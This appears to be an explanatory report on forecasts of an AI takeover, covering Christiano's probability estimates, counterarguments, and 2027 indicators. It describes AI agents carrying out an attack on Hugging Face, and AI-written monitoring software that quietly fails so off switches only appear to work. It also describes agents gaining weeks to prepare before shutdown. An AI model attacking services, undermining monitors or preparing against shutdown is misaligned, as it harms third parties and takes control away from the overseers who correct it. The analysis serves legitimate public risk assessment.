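In a lecture in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, and he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military.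 Christiano thinks the chance of this is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year if nobody slows down. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI.

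In Christiano's reasoning, AI speeds up AI research, and models improve each other faster and faster until developers can no longer control what they are building. Developers may not notice in time, because companies' methods of assessing risk are immature. Even if they do notice, stopping could have serious consequences, because a rival could steal the model, or the methods for building it, and carry on. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that, according to Christiano, unsophisticated intruders had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms.

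He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. If he is right about both timetables, superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving about when companies finish preparing for it. He admits that few people share his view. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also wrote, when he joined the board, that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

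These probabilities are one expert's judgement, as there are no earlier takeovers to derive them from. They depend on two claims that Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute. One is that AI research can speed itself up enough to produce superintelligence within a year or so, before the need for experiments, limited computing power or poor judgement slows it down. The other is that such a system would be hard to control even if it had learned everything it knew inside a data centre. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it to struggle in the outside world, where people still control most of the money, land and weapons. The July agents fit their view better than Christiano's, because they mostly waited when Hugging Face locked them out, but much more capable agents might not.

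People could also lose the power to stop AI before anyone notices. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when AI systems are visibly in charge from an earlier "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He considers it unlikely but realistic that people could pass this point in 2027. For example, a company might let AI write the software that monitors its other AI systems. Every off switch would still appear to work, because nobody would have had a reason to use it, and the company might only discover years later that the monitoring never worked.

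### What 2027 could settle

Some measurements that companies and METR already make should come out differently depending on who is right. The figures below extend the trends described above:

| Measurement | If rapid growth continues | If growth slows or real work lags |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon in July 2027 | About 170 hours | About 80 hours or less |
| Tasks of four to eight hours that OpenAI's agents finish without help, October 2027 | About 80% | Not much more than today's 35% |
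| Anthropic's research tasks with no human involvement, end of 2027 | A large share | None or almost none |

The time horizon is the least useful of these for settling the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a horizon of 170 hours and still expect slow adoption. OpenAI's figure is better because it comes from real work, though the company's researchers could raise it by delegating easier tasks. Hiring is the best test of the AI Futures Project's forecast. If AI companies are still competing to hire human researchers in December 2027, the superhuman AI researcher has almost certainly not arrived.

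More proofs of famous theorems would do little to settle how long low autonomy will last, because people on both sides now expect AI to keep doing well where a program can check the answer. A year without a catastrophe would not refute Christiano either, because he thinks 2027 will most likely pass without one. His forecast for superintelligence and the AI Futures Project's forecast for the superhuman researcher both assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so neither can be tested if governments or companies do.

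The most useful new evidence about permission would come from Anthropic repeating its study of tool calls. If the share of calls with a human involved fell sharply in medicine, law or finance, the case for slow adoption would be much weaker. If it fell only in software, the result would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of caution where mistakes do the most harm.

The main indicator of whether people will keep the power to stop and correct AI agents is how long developers take to notice that an agent is doing something it shouldn't. OpenAI took nine days to learn that it was behind the Hugging Face attack, and months to notice some of its other cases. If companies start catching such incidents within hours, and before the victims do, people may be able to keep control of agents that work alone for a month. If companies still take weeks while agents become several times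 more capable, an off switch will be of little use because the agents will have had weeks to prepare before anyone tries to use it.
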